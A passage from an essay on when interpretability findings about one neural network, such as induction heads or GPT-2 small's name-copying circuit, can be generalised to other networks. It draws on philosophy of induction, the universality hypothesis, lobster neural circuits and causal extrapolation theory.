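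A smaller $a$ means the researcher expects a more uniform class. With $a = 1$, every share is equally likely. With $a = 0.05$, there is about an 80% chance that the share is below 1% or above 99%. With $a = 10$, the researcher expects a mixed class, with a 95% chance that the share is between about 29% and 71%.

The researcher now studies one network and finds the mechanism. The distribution becomes Beta$(a+1, a)$, and the chance that the next network has the mechanism is the mean of that distribution:

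$$P(\text{next has it} \mid \text{one has it}) = \frac{a+1}{2a+1}$$

After $n$ positive cases in a row, it is $(a+n)/(2a+n)$. The results differ enormously:

| $a$ | Expected class | Chance the next network has it | Chance the next ten all have it | Positive cases needed to match the top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Nearly all or nearly none have it | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 1 | Any share is equally likely | 0.67 | 0.17 | 20 |
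| 10 | Roughly half have it | 0.52 | 0.006 | 200 |

All three researchers started with an estimate of 50% and saw the same result. One now has good grounds for a claim about the next network and fair grounds for a claim about the next ten. Another has learned almost nothing about either and would need to see 200 successes in a row to have equally strong grounds.

Two networks agree if both have the mechanism or both lack it. Under the same Beta distribution, the probability that two randomly chosen members of the class agree, before anyone has examined a network, is also $(a+1)/(2a+1)$. The researcher who ends up at 95% was therefore already 95% sure that any two networks would agree. Finding the mechanism showed which way they agree but did not raise that figure. As $a$ shrinks towards zero, the assumption approaches Davies and Russell's rule that all have it or none do.

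The calculation assumes that the finding about the first network is correct. In a uniform class, a mistake about that network becomes a mistake about all of them, so it is worth running thousands of interventions on it to check the finding. In a mixed class, even perfect knowledge of the first network moves the estimate for the second by only two percentage points.

Someone still has to say what $a$ should be. Davies suggests estimating how uniform a new class is from classes that people already know. Suppose that someone on a desert island meets a green bird of an unfamiliar species and wonders whether the next one will be green. They know ten other species. In nine, the birds nearly always match in colour. In the tenth they vary a lot, and the tenth is by far the most common. Davies's measure averages over species:

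$$U = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} w_i \Pr(\text{two members of species } i \text{ match})$$

Here $p$ is the number of species and $w_i$ gives more weight to the species with better samples. If two birds always match in the nine species and match 20% of the time in the tenth, then $U$ is 0.92 with equal weights. That is a better guide to a new species than an average over individual birds, which could be not far above 0.2 because the tenth species is common and would dominate the average.

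The same method would work for networks, with training recipes in place of species. Researchers would train several networks from each of many recipes, record how often a mechanism found in one network also appeared in others from the same recipe, and average over recipes. That average could justify generalizing from a single network trained with a new recipe, but only if the new recipe resembled the ones already studied.

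### Where the warranting fact comes from

The main objection to this approach is that a single case is not enough if the fact that warrants generalizing from it was learned by studying many cases. Norton seems to concede this in his history of chemistry. He says that before the work of Lavoisier and others in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, it was quite hard to know which properties of a substance would be the same in every sample. Modern chemists can stop at one sample because they rely on earlier chemists' study of many.

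In its most general form, the objection is David Hume's problem of induction. We can't justify relying on past experience by pointing out that this has worked in the past, since that relies on past experience again. Norton replies that the problem is fatal only for theories that justify induction by a universal rule. A defender of such a rule has to show that it is reliable by generalising over the occasions when it worked, then justify that generalisation by another one over generalisations, and so on for ever, which nobody does or could do. On Norton's theory, one fact about the world rests on other facts, which rest on others in turn, and scientists trace these chains back when they explain why they believe something. He admits that he doesn't know where the chains end. They might end harmlessly in plain facts of experience or turn out to be circular, but he claims that nobody has shown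 the regress to be infinite or harmful.

The philosopher John Worrall disagrees in *For Universal Rules, Against Induction* (2010). He argues that Norton's local inferences, if they are any good, must involve general principles, and that those principles need support of their own, which threatens to bring back the usual difficulties. Worrall thinks Norton sees this threat but does not deal with it adequately. Worrall would replace induction with a sophisticated form of hypothetico-deduction, in which scientists propose a general hypothesis, derive predictions from it and test them. A researcher who followed this advice would treat "every network from this recipe has the circuit" as a conjecture and look for a network that lacks it.

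In *Reviving Material Theories of Induction*, McCaskey (2020), a more sympathetic critic, accepts most of Norton's case against universal schemas. But he objects that "the facts justify it" gives scientists too little guidance, because they want to know how to combine facts to draw an inference. He notes that Curie relied on more than one principle about crystals. She had extracted her radium chloride by crystallising it repeatedly, and had worked with it alongside barium chloride for years.

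McCaskey thinks that supporting a general claim is mostly a matter of good classification. Suppose that French, Russian and Chinese gunpowder all get hot when ignited, and someone asks whether all gunpowder does. McCaskey says Francis Bacon would have laughed at the idea of surveying more countries and tried to find out what heat is instead. With good enough definitions, a researcher can make a property a condition of belonging to a class, so the general statement has no exceptions. But someone must still find out whether each new thing belongs to the class. If the class is "models that compare numbers this way", every member does so by definition, but nobody can tell whether a model is a member without looking inside it.

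Still, McCaskey's emphasis seems right for neural networks, whose usual categories come from engineers. "Transformer" and "language model" describe how people built a network and what it is for. For some mechanisms, one case may support a claim about the whole category, as with bismuth, but for others it may not, as with wax. For example, Qwen models share a circuit for number comparison while other families differ, so finding the circuit in one Qwen model supports a claim about Qwen models but not about transformers in general.

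One can take the objection seriously without first solving Hume's problem. The view can admit that the facts warranting a generalisation come from many cases, as long as these need not be cases of the generalisation itself. Russell (1986), in *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction*, distinguishes direct evidence for a generalisation, which consists of its own positive and negative instances, from indirect evidence, which consists of higher-level regularities in the world. A chemist with one sample of a new element has a single piece of direct evidence and an enormous amount of indirect evidence. Stated this way, the view is quite defensible, because one case can be enough to support a general claim when earlier work by others has established the relevant higher-level regularities.

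For most published circuits, nobody has done them. Direct evidence from other seeds is usually missing too, as Biderman and colleagues observed. Indirect evidence could make up for this gap, but only if researchers had retrained enough other networks, and traced enough mechanisms in them, to learn which kinds tend to recur.

### What understanding the mechanism adds

So far, understanding the case has made little difference to whether we can generalise from it. Chemists could generalise about the melting points of elements long before the 1920s, when physicists traced the properties of elements to the quantum behaviour of electrons. And a chemist could understand one piece of wax perfectly, down to its exact mixture of hydrocarbons, without knowing at what temperature the next piece will melt. Yet people who defend single-case inference have a reason for usually insisting that the case be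 well understood.

Understanding a mechanism can show a researcher when it works. The chemist who has analysed the wax knows that the mixture matters, whatever the shape of the candle. Cartwright's emetic works if the patient has not yet absorbed much of the poison. The circuit in GPT-2 small detects the repeated name, so repeating both names can cause errors. Such knowledge supports the conditional claim that if another network contains heads that do the same jobs and feed into each other in the same way, and nothing else interferes, it should pick the right name on ordinary sentences and make more errors on sentences that repeat both names.

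Even a perfect account of one circuit gives no reason to expect those conditions in other networks. A doctor who knows how the emetic works still doesn't know how many poisoned patients took it in time. For networks, the reason would have to concern how they came to be as they are. Wang, Variengien and colleagues compare their work to the study of model organisms. In biology, ancestry provides such a reason, because it determines gross physical structure, as Davies and Russell list. Networks trained from separate random starting weights have no common ancestor, so the comparison is less convincing for them than for a network and its fine-tuned versions, which share one.

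A theory can sometimes justify generalizing from one case by excluding the alternatives. Norton's example is Newton's argument about gravity. An inverse-square force explains why the planets follow fixed ellipses, but other forces might explain it too. For nearly circular orbits, Newton proved that a force proportional to $1/r^n$, where $r$ is the distance to the sun, would make the long axis of the orbit turn at a rate from which $n$ can be calculated. The axes of the planets' orbits stay fixed, so $n$ must be 2. The equivalent for interpretability would be a proof that a certain architecture, trained on a certain task, can succeed in only one way. Studying one network would then be enough, and in a sense the proof would make even that unnecessary.

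Without a result of that kind, understanding the mechanism mainly helps a researcher decide what to check. The chemist can analyse the mixture in a second candle without melting it. Someone who knows how GPT-2 small picks the right name can look in another network for heads that detect repetition and heads that copy names. Philosophers call the general method comparative process tracing, and it requires examining the inside of the second network.

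## The view that networks converge on the same mechanisms

The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar mechanisms. If this is true, it would justify applying findings from one network to others trained on similar tasks, and researchers could skip much of the work of looking inside each new network.

### From matched units to a periodic table

The idea developed in research on image recognition. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. Their accuracies were nearly equal, from 58.65% to 58.84%. To test whether the networks had also learned the same features (the patterns in an image that units respond to), Li and colleagues paired each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of another that had the most correlated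 activations. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. The two networks shared a core set of features, but each also had some with no counterpart in the other.

Some of the mismatch may come from matching units one to one. If one network uses six units to represent faces and another uses five, one unit is left unmatched even though both networks represent much the same thing. Li and colleagues found small groups of units that covered the same range of patterns in different networks, although the individual units differed.

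Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, extended the claim from features to circuits, proposing that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. In four image networks with different architectures, they had found curve detectors, which respond to curved edges at a particular angle, and unexpected units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. They called this evidence anecdotal and the claim deliberately speculative. They explained that correlated activity between units would not settle the claim, because a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies would be active on many of the same images. Better evidence would come from tracing matching features through several layers of several networks and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them.

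Olah and colleagues thought that the way researchers should study neural networks depended on how far universality held. If it held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it for every model. If it were mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one by one and "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also allowed for an intermediate case, in which some lessons transfer between models and others don't.

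### One solution or a family of them

The strong form of the universality hypothesis is that all networks that learn a task learn the same circuit for it. The weak form is that each network learns one of a shared family of solutions, and that chance or design determines which one. Small networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group are the usual example of the weak form.

The two forms support quite different inferences. Suppose a share $p_i$ of networks use solution $i$. The probability that two randomly chosen networks use the same one is

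$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

If there is only one solution, the probability that two randomly chosen networks share it is 1. If 90% of networks use one solution and 10% use another, the probability that two networks match is 0.82. With five equally common solutions it is only 0.2, so a circuit found in one network is probably not the one used in the next. A researcher who knew all five would still know what to look for, but studying one network reveals only one solution, not how many others there are.

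### Induction heads

The best case for universality in language models is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. For example, if a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" comes up again, the head helps the model predict "Dursley" (treating each word as one token for simplicity). *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how an induction head works together with a second head in an earlier layer.

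1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each position to the one after it. The position of "Dursley" now carries a record that "Mrs" came just before.
2. In the later layer, the induction head acts at the second "Mrs". It looks for earlier positions whose record matches the current token, finds "Dursley", and raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

Induction heads apply the same procedure to any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues could test for it with repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help. The procedure can also cause mistakes. After induction heads formed, models got worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

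Induction heads help a network predict text because documents repeat themselves. A name that appears once will probably appear again, and an induction head can complete it even if it never occurred in the training data. Any network that learns to predict ordinary text would therefore benefit from having one.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. In the models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly within the first few billion tokens. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text, as measured by how much lower their prediction error was at the 500th token than at the 50th. This difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. At 0.4 nats, a model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Small models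 trained only on books went through the same change.

The evidence that induction heads *cause* this improvement is strong only for small models. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the ability to learn from context. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, and Trott notes that researchers still disagree about how directly the heads contribute to this ability. But for the universality hypothesis, it matters only that the heads recur, and the evidence for that is stronger.

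Some of the evidence comes from outside the original team. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that induction heads appeared reliably in two-layer models. His group replaced each head's attention with a simple rule. For the previous-token head, the rule "attend to the previous token" recovered 99% of what the head contributed. For the induction head, a rule that looked for exact matches recovered about 65%, and allowing for longer matches added another 10%. The two-step account therefore describes these heads well but leaves out perhaps a quarter of what the induction head does. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student, found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which other organisations had trained.

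### Why one layer is not enough

An attention head computes where to attend by comparing information at the current position with information at earlier ones. In a one-layer model, no earlier head has run, so the position of "Dursley" contains nothing about "Mrs". The induction mechanism therefore needs two layers. As this predicts, Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in their one-layer models and no sudden improvement in using earlier text.

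Taken alone, this is weak evidence. That one-layer models lack induction heads follows almost by logic from how attention works, and they might fail to improve for any number of other reasons. So Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to do the previous-token head's job for it. Each head has a key for every position $j$, a list of numbers $k_j$ that it uses to decide whether to attend there. They mixed in the key of the position before:

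$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. With this change, a one-layer model did show the sudden improvement, and a two-layer model showed it earlier than usual. This is the paper's strongest evidence for universality because it suggests that networks learn the mechanism as soon as their architecture makes it easy enough, as one would expect if the training objective strongly favours it.

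For two-layer attention-only models, there is also an argument by elimination that induction heads account for in-context learning. In such a model, earlier text can affect the output only through attention heads. The only rival to induction heads that Olsson and colleagues could identify was a head that simply copies earlier tokens. One-layer models have those heads too, yet their in-context learning does not improve. Unlike Newton's argument by elimination, this one covers only the rivals that somebody thought of.

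The argument can miss a different mechanism, which Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of in some of GPT-2's induction heads. In this mechanism, an earlier head at the second "Mrs" finds the first "Mrs" and copies its position in the text. The later head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to whatever is there. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained could not do this, because their design keeps information about position out of the running list.

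Both kinds count as induction heads because Olsson and colleagues define the term by what a head does with repeated random tokens. The operation recurs very widely, but networks have at least two ways to carry it out, and a design choice partly determines which are available. Under this weak form of universality, someone who had studied only the Anthropic models in the paper could correctly predict that GPT-2 continues repeated patterns, but still be wrong about how it does so.

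### Reasons to expect convergence

The argument from repetition in text is specific to induction heads. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes much more generally that networks are converging on the same representation of the world, even when they are trained on different data, with different objectives, or on images rather than text. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes for each input, and two representations are alike if inputs that are similar in one are also similar in the other. The proposed explanation for the convergence is that the same world produces both the images and the text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, as networks see only images or text.

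Huh and colleagues give three reasons why training should lead there:

- Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer are good at many tasks than at a few.
- If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to get close to it.
- Deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think that larger ones do so more strongly. Otherwise, extra capacity might just give a network more ways to be different.

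They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. Suppose the world consists of separate events, and each event produces exactly one picture and one caption. A network sees only the pictures and learns to tell pairs that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. Write $f(x)$ for the list of numbers it computes for picture $x$. Under some smoothness conditions, the best it can do is to make

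$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c$$

The left side measures how similar the two lists are. The right side measures how much more often $x_a$ occurs near $x_b$ than it occurs in general, plus a constant. The same equation should hold for a second network trained only on captions. Since pictures and captions correspond one to one, the probabilities are the same, so pictures that are similar in the first network have captions that are similar in the second.

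Huh and colleagues point out that networks with different information cannot converge completely. For example, no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Consistent with this, they found that language models matched vision models more closely when captions were more detailed. They also concede that researchers' shared tastes and hardware may be making networks alike. Convergence caused by shared design choices would be weak evidence about networks built differently.

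The argument from many tasks also doesn't establish that networks converge on the same mechanisms. Far fewer solutions may work well for a hundred tasks than for ten, but those solutions could still be very different from each other.

### Tests of the Platonic hypothesis

Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using captioned images from Wikipedia. They checked whether an image's nearest neighbours in a vision model were the same items as its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was weak agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

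*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) provides a way to judge such scores. With ten neighbours among 1,024 items, two unrelated representations would overlap by about 0.01. A score of 0.16 is therefore far above chance, but it means sharing fewer than two neighbours in ten.

Gröger and colleagues mainly criticize measures that compare all the similarities at once, because these scores rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider layers leave more room for chance similarity, and deeper networks provide more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that images and captions no longer matched, repeated the whole procedure, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

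Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured by centred kernel alignment, a widely used overall measure, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by neighbour overlap. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are close together, but not on how far apart they are, and call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student.

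Even this narrower claim is in dispute. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested neighbour overlap on larger sets of images and captions, and found that it falls sharply if the number of neighbours stays fixed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that a larger set makes the test stricter. Among a thousand photographs, the ten nearest to a picture of a spaniel may be other dogs. Among a million, they may all be spaniels on grass, and two networks that both group dogs together could easily differ on which of those spaniels are nearest. When the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the set, the overlap stays fairly stable, at least for some of the models tested.

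Shi and colleagues also question the correction that Gröger and colleagues used, showing that correcting the best score over all pairs of layers can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, this correction turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When the layers were fixed, the trend in centred kernel alignment kept its direction, so they regard convergence in overall structure as an open question.

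Researchers disagree about how to interpret the evidence for convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls that evidence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus about what representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the convergence hypothesis may count spurious correlations as genuine representation. The safest reading is probably that capable networks represent roughly the same things as similar, and that the amount of finer agreement depends heavily on how it is measured.

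These measures don't show whether networks share mechanisms, because two networks could place the same inputs near each other through different steps. Trott suggests that if the Platonic hypothesis is right, larger and better language models might also have more similar mechanisms. That is a reasonable guess, but it needs its own evidence.

A theorem that a certain circuit must form would be evidence that networks converge on the same mechanisms. Shi and colleagues prove weaker results about two simplified models. In a network that compresses and reconstructs its inputs using only linear steps, the training procedure determines whether separate runs produce the same distances between the representations of inputs. In a model of contrastive learning, two networks with different objectives will, given enough data, rank these distances in the same order, but the distances themselves will not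 match. Several of the predictions fail in trained networks that do not meet the theorems' assumptions.

### Was it a favourable example?

A critic could accept everything above about induction heads but argue that they are about the easiest case, because they do something simple that is useful in almost any text. A circuit for a rarer or more complicated task might vary much more across networks.

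Trott's account of why induction heads recur across networks also gives some indication of where to expect less convergence. One reason they recur is that they work on tokens rather than on a category that researchers brought to the study, which ties their function closely to the training objective. Another is that the operation is concrete but can serve more abstract purposes. For example, Olsson and colleagues found a head that copies random sequences and also helps with translation, by looking back at an earlier version of the sentence and attending to the word to be translated next.

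Trott arrived at these criteria by asking what was special about induction heads, so the success of induction heads can't count as evidence for them. In Trott's own case study, heads that attend to the previous token developed at very similar points in training across seeds of the Pythia models. But these heads are half of the induction mechanism, so the case study isn't a very independent test either.

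The criteria make predictions about other circuits. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, the previous-token heads and induction heads meet the criteria well. The S-inhibition heads meet them less well, since Wang and colleagues describe their function partly in terms of a grammatical subject. If Trott is right, researchers should expect to find the heads that track repeated tokens in other language models, but should be much less confident of finding the rest of the circuit arranged around them in the same way.

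## The view that a mechanism must be checked in each new network

The cautious view is that researchers should test expectations like these by looking inside the new network before relying on a mechanism there, even if the two networks seem alike from outside. Much of the case for this view comes from biology, where researchers have long had to decide what a finding in one animal shows about another.

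### One rhythm, many circuits

In lobsters and crabs, a small cluster of nerve cells called the stomatogastric ganglion produces a steady pattern known as the pyloric rhythm. A pacemaker fires, then a neuron called LP, then a group of neurons called PY. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the cells and their connections must be set to produce this pattern.

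They simulated a simplified circuit with one cell of each kind and seven synapses, the connections through which these cells inhibit each other. Each synapse could take five or six strengths, from 0 (no connection) to 100 nanosiemens, strong enough to hold the receiving cell almost fixed. They also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. They simulated every combination, a total of $5^6 \times 6^4 = 20{,}250{,}000$ circuits.

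In about 4 million of these (20%), the cells fired in the right order. For a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues used recordings from 99 lobsters to set normal ranges for 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. The rhythms of 452,516 circuits (2.2%) fell within all 15 ranges. These circuits included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from 0 to 100 nanosiemens. The seventh, from LP to PY, was nearly always weak, exceeding 3 nanosiemens in just 0.1% of these circuits. Even among circuits that differed by less than 10% on every feature, most synapses covered the full range.

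*Synergistic plasticity of intrinsic conductance and electrical coupling restores synchrony* reports similar variation in living animals, with conductances ranging five-fold or more across animals whose output is nearly identical.

Trying every combination shows which circuits are possible, but development or training might produce only some of them. Circuits produced by a selective process can still vary widely, however. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes small artificial networks, found by an evolutionary search, that all produced the rhythm with similar timing, although seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range.

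The objection that different parameters need not mean a different mechanism is harder to answer. Prinz and colleagues used only follower cells that fire again after inhibition. They chose LP cells that did so within 250 milliseconds of a weak inhibition, and PY cells that took 300 to 500 milliseconds. So the cells' own properties let LP recover first after the pacemaker had silenced both. A believer in universality could call this difference in recovery time the mechanism and treat the synapse strengths as details, like the numbering of attention heads.

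That seems a fair description of how the rhythm arises, but it is less useful for predicting how the circuit responds to a disturbance. According to *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, circuits with similar activity under normal conditions can respond very differently to a disturbance, and pyloric circuits "crash" in different ways at extreme temperatures. Many interpretability claims are about what an intervention would do, so a claim that is true of one network may be false of another that behaves the same way under ordinary conditions.

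### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) is about the problem of extrapolation, which is how to extend a causal claim from a source that researchers have studied to a target they haven't, when the two probably differ in ways that matter. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the book with the study of language models in mind.

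The simplest policy is to assume that a claim about one network holds for another unless there is a known reason to doubt it. Trott points out that this policy has an odd consequence. People who know less about the source and target networks may extrapolate more freely, because they know of fewer differences between them.

An obvious repair is to extrapolate only when the same mechanism operates in both the source and the target, but checking this makes the source study redundant. Suppose X causes Y by way of Z in the source. To show that the mechanism is the same in the target, researchers must show that X causes Z there and that Z causes Y there. Khosrowi (2019) points out in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that they then already know, without the source study, that X affects Y in the target. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Critics of animal research use it to argue that an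 experiment on rats is either no guide to humans or unnecessary.

To justify extrapolating from one network to another, one has to explain how partial knowledge of the target can be enough. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on extrapolating from animals, adds that the explanation must also work when the source and target differ in causally relevant ways, as they nearly always do in practice.

### Checking only where a difference is likely

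Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism in the source stage by stage, then compare it with the target only at the stages where a significant difference is likely.

His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould, which cause cancer in rats but, as far as researchers could find, not in mice. People exposed to the most potent aflatoxin had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, itself a major cause of liver cancer. A randomised trial would have been unethical, so researchers needed another way to tell whether humans responded to aflatoxins more like rats or more like mice.

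What the body turns a compound into often determines whether it causes cancer, so researchers looked there for differences.

1. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three species, and actually faster in mice.
2. In the second phase, mice neutralised the poison very effectively. Rats and humans did not.
3. In rat liver cells, the product bound to DNA at the base guanine, and these cells had unusually many mutations of one particular type. The same mutations appeared in laboratory cultures of human cells.

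Steel concluded that the rat was the better guide. Nobody had followed the whole process from exposure to tumour in a human being. Trott adds that the human cells had more of the DNA damage than the rats did, so the effect in rats may be a lower bound on the effect in humans. But Trott notes that the difference could be because the human cells were in a dish while the rat cells were in living rats.

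Steel also has a shortcut. Write the mechanism as the chain

$$C \to X \to A \to Z \to B \to E \to Y$$

where $C$ is exposure, $Y$ is cancer, and the species are most likely to differ at $Z$ and $E$. If a change in $C$ still gets through to $E$ in the target, then no difference further up has blocked it, and researchers can check $E$ without checking $Z$. Steel attaches two conditions. There must be no route from $C$ to $Y$ that bypasses $E$, and the earlier stages must leave a distinctive mark on $E$.

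Transformers usually don't meet the first condition. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a head in an early layer can affect the output directly. Finding name mover heads in a second network would not show that its answer depends on them, let alone on a particular set of heads that feed into them. A researcher can block the other routes by ablating everything else, but that requires more experiments on the target network, which the shortcut was supposed to avoid.

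### How much a partial comparison can support

In *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021) argue that comparing mechanisms is much better at stopping an extrapolation than at justifying one. A single relevant difference is enough to stop it, but to justify it researchers have to compare all or most of the stages where a difference is likely, and they seldom know which stages those are.

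Even if every known stage matches, something else in the target may mask the effect. Soldiers on controlled diets lose weight if they exercise more, but people who choose their own meals may respond by eating more. Pérez-González and Iranzo accept aflatoxin as a success for Steel's approach, but report that Steel found no comparable success in the social sciences.

They trust the negative use because the effect could survive a known difference only if something else cancelled that difference exactly, which they consider very unlikely in a complex system. This argument is weaker for neural networks, because training pushes two networks towards the same outputs. Where one has a weaker component, another component may well have grown stronger to compensate. The lobster circuits show how far such compensation can go. A difference in mechanism is therefore a poor reason to predict a difference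 in ordinary behaviour. It is still an excellent reason to deny that the mechanisms are the same, which is often the claim in dispute in interpretability.

Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, questions what the method establishes when it works. The theorem behind it assumes that X promotes Y in the source and that the routes from X to Y do not have opposing effects on Y. Under these assumptions, X promotes Y in the target if and only if some members of the target population have the mechanism in undisrupted form. Russo objects that this is a conclusion about causes and effects, and that several mechanisms could underlie it.

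Toxicologists can accept that, since they mainly want to know whether aflatoxin causes cancer in humans. Interpretability researchers often want to understand the mechanism itself. For example, the two known versions of the induction head have matching last stages but reach them in different ways, so someone who compared only the last stages would miss the difference.

Khosrowi's main objection concerns prediction. In the aflatoxin case, exposure and illness had already occurred in humans, and the question was whether one had caused the other. Policy makers more often want to predict the effect of something nobody has tried in the target population. Giving out free bed nets reduces malaria where people hang them up, but in some places people use them for fishing. Where nobody has given out nets, there are no data on how people would use them. Handing some out to see would be the experiment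 that the extrapolation was meant to replace.

Khosrowi still holds that researchers using comparative process tracing can escape the circle in many cases, though perhaps not in all. They could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes, much as toxicologists tested human cells in a dish. They could also ask residents or local experts what people would do with a free net, while allowing for people misjudging their own behaviour and sometimes having reasons to misreport it.

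### Transportability

There is also a formal theory of when causal results carry over, called transportability, for which Joshi and colleagues cite work by Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl. Its simplest formula corrects for a known difference in the make-up of two populations:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_w P(y \mid do(x), w)\, P^*(w)$$

The stars mark the target, and $do(x)$ means that someone sets X to the value $x$ rather than observing it. The effect depends on some characteristic $w$. The formula weights the source's result for each value of $w$ by how common that value is in the target.

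Khosrowi uses the example of smaller school classes, which might help more where teachers are better. Suppose smaller classes add 10 points to test scores under good teachers and 2 under poor ones. A district where 80% of teachers are good gains 8.4 points on average, and one where 30% are good should gain 4.4.

This works only if the effect for each kind of teacher is the same in both districts. Khosrowi writes the outcome as

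$$Y = c + bX + gWX + v$$

where $W$ is teacher quality and $v$ covers other causes. One more unit of $X$ changes $Y$ by $b + gW$. Reweighting corrects for a difference in $W$, but the prediction will be wrong if $g$ differs too, or if $W$ plays another role altogether in the target. Extra tuition, for instance, might help pupils in one place and stigmatise them in another. The surest way to learn $g$ in the target is an experiment that varies both $X$ and $W$ there, which leads straight back into the circle.

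The formula fits the case of a single network given different prompts fairly well. $x$ is an intervention on the network and $w$ is the kind of prompt. The source and target have the same weights, so the result for a given kind of prompt should carry over if $w$ captures everything that matters about the prompts. Joshi and colleagues ask whether researchers could use transportability in this way to predict, before editing a model, which prompts the edit should work on.

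The same weighting applies to changes in the prompt. If half the prompts given to GPT-2 small include the added sentence about Mary (23% errors) and half include the one about John (0.4% errors), the overall error rate should be 11.7%.

Between two separately trained networks, a researcher can't even write the formula down without further work. "Set the output of head 9.9 to zero" refers to one particular head in GPT-2 small, not to whichever head has that number elsewhere. When all the weights differ, the networks have no internal variable in common until someone describes both at a more abstract level, with a variable such as "the contribution of the heads that copy names". Call this $m$, and write $S$ for the source network and $T$ for the target:

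$$P_T(y \mid do(m)) = \sum_w P_S(y \mid do(m), w)\, P_T(w)$$

To use this version, a researcher needs grounds for believing all of the following:

- Both networks have parts that play the role of $m$.
- All the ways of setting those parts that count as the same value of $m$ have the same effect on the output.
- For each kind of prompt, that effect is the same in both networks.

A researcher has to look inside the target network to find the parts that play the role of $m$, unless some warranting fact guarantees that they exist. The requirement of a single effect can fail even within one network, because setting a head's output to zero and replacing it with an average both count as removing its contribution but can change the network's output by different amounts. Whether the effect is equally large in both networks is also very close to what the researcher wanted to find out. Two networks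 might contain the same circuit but differ in how well later heads compensate when someone ablates it.

Predicting the direction of an effect in a new network requires less similarity between networks than predicting its size. To predict that removing the name-copying heads will make the right answer less likely, a researcher only needs the effect to have the same direction in both networks. Steel's theorem also concerns whether a cause promotes an effect, not how much. Researchers extrapolating between networks would probably do well to predict only the direction of an effect and measure its size in each network.

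### When researchers can open the target

The philosopher Francesco Guala took a simpler view than Steel. According to Russo, Guala agreed that mechanisms are central but held that it remains an empirical hypothesis that a particular result carries over. Steel replied that this does not resolve the circle. As Trott puts the reply, testing the hypothesis in the target is fine when possible, but researchers typically use a source because they can't test the target.

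This reply is much weaker when the target network has open weights, which anyone can download. A researcher can run the same kinds of intervention on the target as on the source, using the prompts of interest, and undo them afterwards. In Khosrowi's example, this would be like handing out the bed nets, seeing what happens and taking them back. Masking is also less of a worry, because the researcher can measure the output of the whole network as well as the contribution of the parts they have identified.

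If researchers can study the target network directly, the circle becomes a question of how much work the source network saves them. The source is then useful mainly because it suggests where to look. This could save a lot, because in He and colleagues' experiments the pilot and the search took over 20 times as many interventions as the certificates did.

Let $F$ be the cost of finding a candidate circuit from scratch and $C$ the cost of checking one, and let $p$ be the chance that the source's circuit, suitably reworded, is also in the target. Starting afresh costs $F + C$. Trying the known circuit first costs, on average,

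$$C + (1-p)(F + C)$$

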